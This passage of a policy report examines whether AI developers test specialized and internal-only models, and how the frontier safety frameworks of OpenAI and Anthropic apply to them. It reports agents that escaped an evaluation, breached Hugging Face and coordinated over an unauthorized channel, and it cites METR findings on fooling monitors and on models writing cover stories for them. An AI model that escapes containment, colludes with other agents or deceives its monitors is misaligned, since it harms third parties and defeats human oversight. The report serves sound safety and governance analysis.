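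OpenAI says CAISI worked with it to test both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before release. The results would be especially valuable because CAISI had access to both the variant and its parent, but neither organization seems to have published them. Google doesn't appear to have published a test of dangerous cyber skills that compares a specialized model with its parent either. Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.2 Thinking with GPT-5.2-Codex seems to be the only public one by an outside tester, and it favored the general model.

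### Sorting the cases

The table sorts OpenAI's variants by what the published comparisons with a general model support.

| Evidence | Model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capability shown | GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | Beat GPT-5.5 on all three reported tests |
| Higher capability shown | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Beat Sol on two of four reported tests, and also refused far less |
| Only greater willingness shown | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | Trained to refuse less, with almost the same CyberGym score as GPT-5.5 |
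| Only greater willingness shown | GPT-5.2-Codex | Refused far fewer biology questions than GPT-5.2 Thinking, with no reliable lead in cybersecurity |
| No comparison published | GPT-5.4-Cyber | No scores |
| No comparison published | GPT-5.3-Codex | Compared only with models from earlier generations |

Based on OpenAI's description, GPT-6 Cyber would belong among the models with higher capability. GPT-5.3-Codex has the most detailed public test results of any model in the table, but they don't include the one comparison that would show what its specialized training added.

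## Research models used only inside the lab

OpenAI has published at least some scores for most of the specialized models it sells. It has said much less about models that never leave the company, and the best-known of these became public because of an accident in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and the internal-only research model carried out most of the escape and break-in.

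### The model behind the intrusion

The research model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, then the newest general model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained it for persistence and working with other agents, among other capabilities, and only a small number of staff used it. OpenAI began training multiple unreleased research models in May and June, so this was one of several.

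This model is the prototype for Case C, the large internal research model. OpenAI hasn't said whether it and Sol came from the same pretraining, so they may be two versions of one underlying model or two separate models of about the same size.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the model "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests it was headed for customers. On July 28, the company said it was an internal-only prototype and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part. The correction matters for testing because the checks that come with a launch would eventually cover a pre-release model but not a research prototype. By July 28, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model.

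### What is public about its testing

The intrusion happened while OpenAI was testing this model on ExploitGym, a dangerous capability evaluation. That is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that labs test only models they are about to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and turned off the usual classifiers to measure the upper limit of their capabilities, which is good elicitation practice.

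But OpenAI does not seem to have published the result. The research model has no public ExploitGym score and no public rating under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety policy. On July 28, OpenAI said it would take the incident to its Safety Advisory Group under the framework once its investigation was complete, so at least one review was still to come. On September 1, it described another model as the first it had designated Critical, which means it hadn't given the research model that rating by then. It might have rated the model High, as it had rated Sol, or not rated it at all.

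OpenAI uses these evaluations to decide on safeguards for deployment, so a high score would have a clear consequence for a model with a launch date. It's less clear what anyone would have had to do about a high score for a prototype that a few researchers use.

The models breached Hugging Face during a capability test. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its large training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A rule requiring a capability test before internal use would not have prevented this incident and could have caused it. Testing more variants is probably still a good idea, but each test of a strong model with its safeguards off needs serious containment, so testing every variant would be harder than it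 sounds.

### Skill, persistence and bad behavior

The research model could have played the larger part because it was better at hacking than Sol, kept going longer, or was more likely to break rules. There is some evidence for each explanation.

OpenAI called the model more capable than Sol, and its agents drove the main part of the intrusion, which included finding previously unknown flaws, a task that takes real skill. Scores for each model on the same tasks are missing, so the size of any difference in skill is unknown.

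The evidence is better for persistence, which OpenAI had trained for. Most of the trouble came from agents that used extremely large amounts of reasoning. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some had reasoning budgets far beyond those of OpenAI's public products. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through an unauthorized channel. The agents were mostly stuck on problems that may have had no solution, and they rarely gave up.

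Persistence can make a model better at hacking even if it learns nothing new about the subject. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on cybersecurity, one of its common failures was abandoning promising approaches too soon. Training a model to keep trying would reduce that failure. A lab might do this just to get a better research assistant or programmer, and the resulting model could be more dangerous than its knowledge of hacking would suggest.

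Dangerous capability evaluations aren't designed to catch increases in bad behavior like those seen in training runs that contributed to the research model. During one run, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common, and the training then reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what the model did in July. Unauthorized communication between agents also increased during such a run.

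The setup also mattered. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. So some of what happened in July probably came from running models without the instructions and checks that customers' versions have.

Sol's part in the incident makes the comparison harder. Its agents, also running with reduced safeguards, reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private data. A model that customers could already buy was therefore capable of part of the intrusion, at least with its safeguards reduced. But repeating an attack that another agent has described is much easier than inventing one, so this doesn't show whether Sol could have done it alone.

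The number of agents also complicates evaluation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, jointly investigated the incident and counted about 1,200 agents that had communicated, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI concluded that the agents achieved much more by pooling their work than any one of them might have alone. Ordinary benchmarks score a model on separate attempts, so they could seriously underestimate a model whose copies are good at helping each other. The research model had been trained to collaborate, so this problem would have been worse for it than for most models.

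For a fair comparison, the two models would run separately, with equal budgets and no contact between agents. OpenAI may well have such results from before July and could publish the scores without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### Whether the model had reached Critical

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

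Within days of the disclosure, several experts argued that the research model had reached the Critical threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought "it looks awfully like" the model met the criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought that it did on a plain reading. The policy tied a Critical rating to a halt in further development. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating and pointed to its continuing review.

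Johnson also noted, as a weakness in the case, that it isn't clear whether the flaws the agents used covered "all severity levels". Someone could argue that the threshold requires more serious flaws, such as ones that give deep control of an operating system.

The experts' argument is stronger on the other condition. Nobody gave the agents a target, and they worked out their own way of attacking one over several days. OpenAI also acknowledged in its first statement that advanced models can find and exploit new attack paths in real systems without seeing the source code. It is unclear whether Hugging Face counts as a well-protected target, and whether a threshold that refers to "the model" covers hundreds of agents working together. The research model plausibly met this condition, but the wording is loose enough that OpenAI could disagree, and it has not published its reasoning either way.

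### Astra, before and after its release

OpenAI was much more open about Astra, the general model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, given recent tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organizations.

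OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed the rating. OpenAI cited the attacks its experts had tried on a browser and an operating system, as well as a new internal test of 20 serious browser flaws. These flaws had become public only recently, so the model was less likely to have memorized them. Astra took control of the program far more often than Sol, with far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

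OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. During that time, both OpenAI and the public knew that the unreleased model might be Critical. The research model had already caused damage by then but still had no public rating. The most obvious difference between the two is that OpenAI planned to release Astra to customers.

Astra is also the best evidence that a more skilled model can misbehave less. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests. Astra never did, even though it is the better hacker. In a later correction to Astra's system card, OpenAI cautioned that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings, partly because models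 may recognize tests. OpenAI's announcement gave no result for the research model, so the test doesn't show whether that model behaved worse than Sol.

OpenAI stated several times that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. On July 19, in a separate evaluation, agents using a second internal-only model gained unauthorized administrator access within OpenAI's systems. The technical report describes this model as part of Astra's family but with different post-training, the later stage of training "where much of a model's behavior is shaped".

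That makes it the clearest example of an internal variant in the episode. Going by OpenAI's account of post-training, Astra's perfect result on the temptation test is weak evidence of how this other model would do. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any capability scores for it.

### New requirements for training and testing

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. It also introduced rules that apply whether or not it plans to release a model. The main rule, set out in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it covers every use of the model with tools.

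The monitoring first uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity as it writes, then passes anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, a large expense for a company.

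Even after passing their alignment tests, Astra models go through a period of restricted use before staff can use them widely as coding agents.

These rules would have covered the research model because they apply to models based on what they can do, even if customers will never get them. But they aren't rules about dangerous capability evaluations, because a monitor can stop a misbehaving model without measuring how much a variant could help someone build a weapon. The main rule also requires someone to decide whether a model is at Sol's level, which is easy for a new flagship and harder for a smaller model trained heavily in one field.

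Case D, the small biology fine-tune, could fall partly outside the rules for training and use. If a team trained a copy of an Astra model on laboratory records using supervised fine-tuning, without tools, the rule for training wouldn't seem to apply. The rule for use would apply once the team connected the model to tools, but perhaps not if they only asked it questions.

OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

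### METR's tests of four companies' internal models

A few months before the incident, METR had looked at internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how staff used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the work.

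METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies would catch them.

METR measured the agents' ability with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. When progress was easy to check, as in finding vulnerabilities, the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

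On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behavior, but its quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that evading the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time, because they had to reason in readable text to do anything difficult.

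METR judged that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The July incident fits that forecast fairly well. It wasn't quite a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew they were running. But for more than a week OpenAI did not know what they were doing, and it was able to stop them once it investigated.

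This is the best outside evidence on internal models, but it is limited as evidence about variants. METR was mainly assessing the danger from the models' own actions, so its summary doesn't cover whether they could help a person build a biological weapon. The summary describes the models only as the most capable at each company and doesn't mention specialized variants. A company's most dangerous model in biology might well be a biology variant that isn't its most capable model overall, and METR's selection would have missed such a variant.

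METR considers repeated assessments of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model at launch. That seems right for internal models, which may never be launched. METR has since carried out a second exercise, for August to October 2026, and lists it in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### How far internal models are ahead

Public evidence suggests that internal models can be much better than released ones, though hardly any of that evidence is numerical. The larger the gap, the more that tests of the released model can miss.

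*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

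This many sources are hard to dismiss, and neither company disputes the lead in the replies Mills quotes. But the sources are anonymous, "far more powerful" isn't a measurement, and the article gives no test scores. It does mention a proof that anyone can check. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The proof shows that the model is extremely strong at mathematics, but not how much better it is than the released Claude, or whether it is unusually good at biology or hacking.

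Dates give a rough minimum for how long labs have models before customers do. OpenAI was running a model from Astra's family internally by July 19, at least 46 days before customers got Astra. Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and only as a limited release. METR's first assessment covered the two months before that, but METR's summary doesn't name the models, so Mythos Preview may or may not have been among them.

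A newer general model and a variant raise different problems for testing, and the known cases include both.

| Internal model | General model or variant? | Public evidence of a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Astra before September 3 | Newer general model, later released | Critical in cybersecurity, against High for Sol |
| Research model in the Hugging Face incident | Unclear; different training from Sol, and possibly a different underlying model | OpenAI's description of it as more capable, but no scores |
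| Second internal model, from Astra's family | Probably a variant | None |
| Research version of Claude | Unclear | The Riemann proof, with no comparison to the released Claude |
| Models METR tested in February and March | Each company's most capable, unnamed | No published comparison with public models |

Astra, a general model that was a few weeks from release, is the only one with a measured lead. The testing gap for such models is mostly a matter of timing, because the developer will test them eventually and could do so earlier, but a variant that nobody plans to release may never be tested. None of these models is known to be a specialized biology or cybersecurity variant, so there is still no direct public evidence that labs have secret specialized models far ahead of their public ones.

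Testing internal models may also be getting harder. METR's confidence in monitoring depended on models reasoning in readable text. By November, researchers were telling Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. OpenAI found a milder version of this problem in Astra, which was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

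Some insiders would prefer that companies keep their strongest models internal permanently and offer customers products built on them in fields such as science and mathematics. This would reduce the risk of misuse by outsiders, but it would leave more of the most capable models outside any rule that takes effect at release. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

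## Which variants OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers

OpenAI's framework covers a specialized model that the company sells if the model might reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. For models that stay inside the company, coverage depends on undefined terms such as "significant" and "substantial", and an internal committee settles doubtful cases. A small fine-tune that one team uses could easily go untested without anyone breaking the framework's rules.

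### The version in force

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, still appears to be current. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together, but it does not seem to have published a new version. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1, it linked to its page on the April 2025 version and used that version's definition of Critical for cybersecurity. The 2023 definition was harder to meet because it required a model to find and exploit flaws across all software projects, while version 2 requires this only for many well-protected critical systems.

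The revision could change which models need testing. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would apply to a large research model even if nobody planned to sell it. But OpenAI called these initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them, so version 2 still applies for now.

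### What each threshold requires

Version 2 of the framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be an advance like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, at a pace OpenAI could sustain for several months.

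A High rating leads to different requirements in each category.

| Category | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Before external deployment | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

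Security controls protect the model from theft and tampering, including by staff. Safeguards against misuse, such as refusals, monitoring or customer vetting, limit what a malicious user can get from the model. Safeguards against misalignment are meant to stop the model from causing harm on its own initiative.

A biology variant rated High therefore needs strong security from the start, but it needs no safeguards against misuse while only staff use it. This is defensible if the staff are few and OpenAI has screened them. The lack of any misalignment requirement for AI self-improvement is harder to defend, because this threshold describes a model's effect on OpenAI's own research, which a model could have without being released.

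*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on version 2, called the attention to misalignment during internal use a clear improvement on the 2023 text. But it considered the proposed safeguards inadequate. It also argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't state how much assurance those safeguards had to provide.

At the High level, security controls are the only requirement that applies to every category during development. At the Critical level, every category also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI cited this rule when discussing risk management for internal deployment. Under version 2, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical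 standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had updated the framework, and OpenAI had paused only part of its work on the model. OpenAI then described the safeguards it considered necessary at this level, against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model, and concluded that Astra's were sufficient for release. These safeguards were arguably the missing Critical standard, which would mean OpenAI followed its rule, but OpenAI wrote them while Astra was waiting for release. Updating the framework in advance would have avoided this.

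### The scope clauses

The main scope clause applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching ..." and poses risks that an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that lists the ways a deployment could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that remains.

Both parts of this clause matter for variants. If OpenAI makes a small update to a model rated High and sells it with the same protections, the updated model will almost certainly be High too, but the existing report may already cover the risk. If OpenAI instead trains the model to refuse less, a report that relied on those refusals no longer applies, even if the model has gained no new capabilities.

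OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally
- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including "significant agents deployed only internally"
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
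- incremental updates or distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The second example is the clearest evidence that the framework can cover a model that isn't scheduled for release. It also uses "deployment" more broadly than OpenAI's 2023 definition, which was releasing a technology for external impact. Version 2 doesn't give a new definition, so it is unclear whether a model counts as deployed when a few researchers start using it or only when it becomes a regular tool across the company.

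The example about unexpected gains has a practical weakness, because no one can know that an update's gain was unexpectedly large until someone measures the update or at least notices something unusual about it. OpenAI doesn't describe a quick screening test for this in version 2.

A separate clause covers models still in development. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI will choose a suitable checkpoint and apply the framework to it. This clause could cover an unreleased research model, but again only if OpenAI has forecast such a risk.

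The Safety Advisory Group decides whether an ambiguous case is covered. Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment, and the group reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research such as expert testing or laboratory studies. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group's advice, though the board of directors can reverse those decisions.

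OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments", so it could test an internal variant exactly as the framework requires and publish nothing. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's results, but outsiders have no such right.

### Footnote 6

A footnote to the example about updates and distilled models applies to variants that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from a parent model that it found not to cross a High threshold. (Quantizing means storing a model's weights less precisely so that the model costs less to run.) These variants "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly.

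This presumption is a sensible way to save effort when the parent is far below the High threshold, because developers make many fine-tuned versions and most are no more dangerous than the original. The presumption is weaker when the parent is just below the threshold, because even a small gain could put the variant over it. OpenAI's test doesn't consider how far below the threshold the parent is.

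The footnote's presumption doesn't apply when the parent model is rated High. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.5 High in biology when it made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, so it could not have used the footnote to skip biological safety measures for Rosalind. In AI self-improvement, where GPT-5.5 was below High, OpenAI relied on the parent's result. This is consistent with applying the footnote to each category separately, although the wording leaves this unclear.

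However, OpenAI doesn't automatically have to test a variant whose parent reached High. The main scope clause then applies, so it depends on whether the variant might plausibly reach Critical, or differs enough from its parent that the existing Safeguards Report no longer covers it. The footnote mentions "safety measures" but not tests, so it could mean that OpenAI needn't test the variant, or only that it needn't add protections.

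The footnote covers far fewer variants now than when OpenAI wrote it. In April 2025, OpenAI believed that none of its models could pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, so the footnote covered almost any fine-tuned version. OpenAI's main models have since reached High in both fields. The footnote still covers variants of weaker models such as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI placed below High.

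### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The requirement for large-scale internal deployment led to a public dispute in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of not having the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs with long-range autonomy, which it did not believe the model had. OpenAI also said it was confident it had complied with the law.

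Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause a High-level harm such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In version 2, OpenAI mentions it beside the cybersecurity threshold when explaining how a model might escape monitoring. In the next column of the same table, OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of any model that is High in cybersecurity, without making long-range autonomy a condition.

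The Midas Project's reading is closer to the text. OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to do serious damage by itself, but version 2 already lets OpenAI make that argument in a Safeguards Report. "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of five claims that OpenAI can use there, with test results as evidence, to show that a model is safe enough. If OpenAI thought GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, it could have met the requirement by making that case to the Safety Advisory Group.

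OpenAI's interpretation also makes a safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, a capability that OpenAI had found hard to assess. In 2025, OpenAI left this capability out of its main categories, partly because its account of the danger was not yet developed enough.

This affects variants because the disputed rule is the only High-level safeguard in version 2 that internal use triggers. With OpenAI's extra condition, a variant that is very good at finding software flaws but poor at long projects could be used across the company without that safeguard.

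### The four test cases

**Case A**, the biology variant sold to vetted customers, is the easiest to classify. Selling a model to approved customers is still external deployment, and OpenAI lists customer vetting as one possible safeguard against misuse, so vetting doesn't take the model outside the framework. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had a parent rated High, refused less than that parent and had no automatic blocking, so it is hard to rely on the parent's Safeguards Report. OpenAI tested the model and its Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards, as one would expect under the framework.

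**Case B** is the refusal-free variant that a developer keeps for testing. Version 2 practically requires OpenAI to have one, because its tests should use a model with a negligible rate of safety refusals. OpenAI tests this variant as part of testing the release, so its capabilities are probably measured. The gap is in how OpenAI handles the variant after testing. If the parent model is rated High, the security controls apply, but the misuse safeguards apply only to external deployment. OpenAI doesn't specify whether lending the variant to an outside tester counts as external deployment.

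It is unclear whether the framework covers **Case C**, the large internal research model with different training. If the model is clearly more capable than anything OpenAI has released, it should count as a significant internal agent that advances the frontier. If it is about as capable overall but much better at hacking, the answer depends on whether "the capability frontier" means general ability or ability in each field. Reading it as ability in each field would be safer, since the framework sets its thresholds field by field.

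Another problem with the wording is that "large-scale internal deployment" doesn't seem to cover the prototype involved in the July 2026 incident, because only a small number of staff used it. Yet about 1,200 agents communicated during the incident, and they could do far more than a few people typing questions. A rule based on the number of agents or the computing power they use would address this danger better than one based on the number of staff.

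Protections designed for customers don't necessarily help with an internal model either. After retrospective testing, OpenAI concluded that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident, but the models were running without them. Testing before use can also miss problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

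The framework's coverage is weakest for **Case D**, a dozen researchers' biology fine-tune. The model isn't deployed externally, and it probably doesn't advance the frontier enough to count as a significant internal agent. It could count as an update with an unexpectedly large gain, but only if someone measures the gain. If the parent is High in biology, the team can't use footnote 6 to assume that the fine-tune is safe, but no other clause clearly requires them to test it.

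Even a High result would change little for this team, because the parent model's security controls should already apply and the misuse safeguards wouldn't apply until OpenAI offered the model to outsiders. The main reason to test would be to learn whether the extra training had brought the model to Critical, which would require OpenAI to stop development. A short fine-tune on ordinary laboratory records probably wouldn't do that, though this becomes less certain as parent models improve.

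OpenAI's newer monitoring would catch some misuse of such a model. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. This should cover the team's model in Case D once it has tools, but monitoring doesn't measure capability.

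### The 2023 promise to test specialized versions

OpenAI once promised something closer to what Case D needs. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI said it would run its evaluations on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse" as well as on base models with well-designed prompts, because fine-tuning might bring out more of a model's dangerous ability and it wanted to test the worst case it knew of. Steven Adler credited only OpenAI with this commitment.

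Under Version 2's narrower standard, tests should approximate what a likely attacker could get out of the model OpenAI is about to deploy. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version that hardly ever refuses. It adjusts the rest of the testing to the access it expects attackers to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

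OpenAI's practice since then matches the new standard. It fine-tuned gpt-oss on dangerous skills because anyone could download the weights, and it reported no such fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra, whose weights it keeps private. The Astra assessment seems to fall short of the 2023 promise but is consistent with version 2. In the change log for version 2, OpenAI described the new text as adding detail on its elicitation approach and didn't mention that it had narrowed a commitment.

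There is a reasonable case for the change, because task-specific fine-tuning is expensive and customers who can only send prompts to a model can't retrain it. If OpenAI later lets them fine-tune the model, that is a significant change in deployment, and the framework calls for a new assessment if the old one no longer fits.

But this reasoning applies only to outsiders who don't have the weights. A thief would have them, and so do the OpenAI teams that make specialized variants. The 2023 approach would have given some idea of how dangerous a biology or hacking variant could become before anyone built one. Under version 2, OpenAI can assess a release thoroughly against its likely attackers and still know little about what its own staff could make from the same model.

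### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published a second policy on May 28, 2026, mainly to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new policy has a much lower threshold for harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

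OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is narrower on internal models, however. It applies to models the company has deployed externally, but to internal models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Even a highly capable biology variant that stays inside the company therefore seems to fall outside the framework's coverage of weapons risks. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the document also depends on legal thresholds for computing power.

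For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risk and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think its earlier conclusion no longer holds. One of its examples is a model whose capabilities "materially change through further post-training", which describes a specialized variant well. OpenAI will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, though it can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

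The document also describes "lighter-touch" evaluations, which OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. Version 2 lacks this sort of quick screening test. If OpenAI ran one on every substantial internal fine-tune, it would close much of the gap in Case D with fairly little work. But OpenAI only says that it "may" run them, and a team's private fine-tune wouldn't obviously trigger one.

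### Who applies the framework now

Because so many terms are undefined, a lot depends on the people who interpret them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

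TNW noted that nobody disputes the division of responsibility by subject, and that the disagreement is only over whether to call it the end of the team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The Frontier Governance Framework, written a few months earlier, still lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to the framework.

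The reorganization doesn't break any rule in version 2, which gives oversight to the Safety Advisory Group and assigns no duties to a Preparedness team. The 2023 framework had made a Preparedness team responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting.

The new arrangement could help with variants if the biology lead works closely with the people who train biology models, who would know about a fine-tune long before a separate safety team did. It could also make some changes easier to miss, such as GPT-5.2-Codex answering biology questions more readily, because a biology lead might not think to check a coding model.

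## Which variants the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers cover

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies cover released specialized models, though Google can exempt small private releases. For internal models, both policies focus on those that might do damage on their own or speed up AI research. Neither policy clearly requires testing whether an internal model could help someone build a biological weapon, so a model fine-tuned for biology and used by one team can go untested at either company, as it can at OpenAI. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI write their thresholds for "models" or "frontier AI", so these companies mostly decide for themselves how to treat variants.

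### Anthropic's move from test schedules to risk reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anthropic (2026) still lists it as current on its policy page, which was updated on December 2.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a schedule for testing, originally every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the trigger to six months of accumulated improvements from further training, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change to avoid rushed work. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of the tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

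A fixed schedule is useful for variants because tests come due even if nobody has noticed a gain. A short biology fine-tune takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train its parent model, so it would never have reached the fourfold threshold. The six-month limit would at least have led to another round of tests, though not necessarily of the fine-tune.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

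The new policy has no fixed testing interval, but Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include capability and alignment evaluations for every model in its scope, so the scope now largely determines which models the policy requires Anthropic to test.

### Which models the risk reports have to cover

A Risk Report covers every model that Anthropic has "publicly deployed" by a chosen date. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model "could pose risks related to high-stakes misalignment or automated R&D" that significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, these internal models include any that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

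Anthropic's condition for including internal models doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. If an internal model is in scope because of its autonomy, Anthropic must also assess it for weapons risks. But a biology model, however good at virology, stays out of scope if it is no more likely to act on its own and doesn't speed up research.

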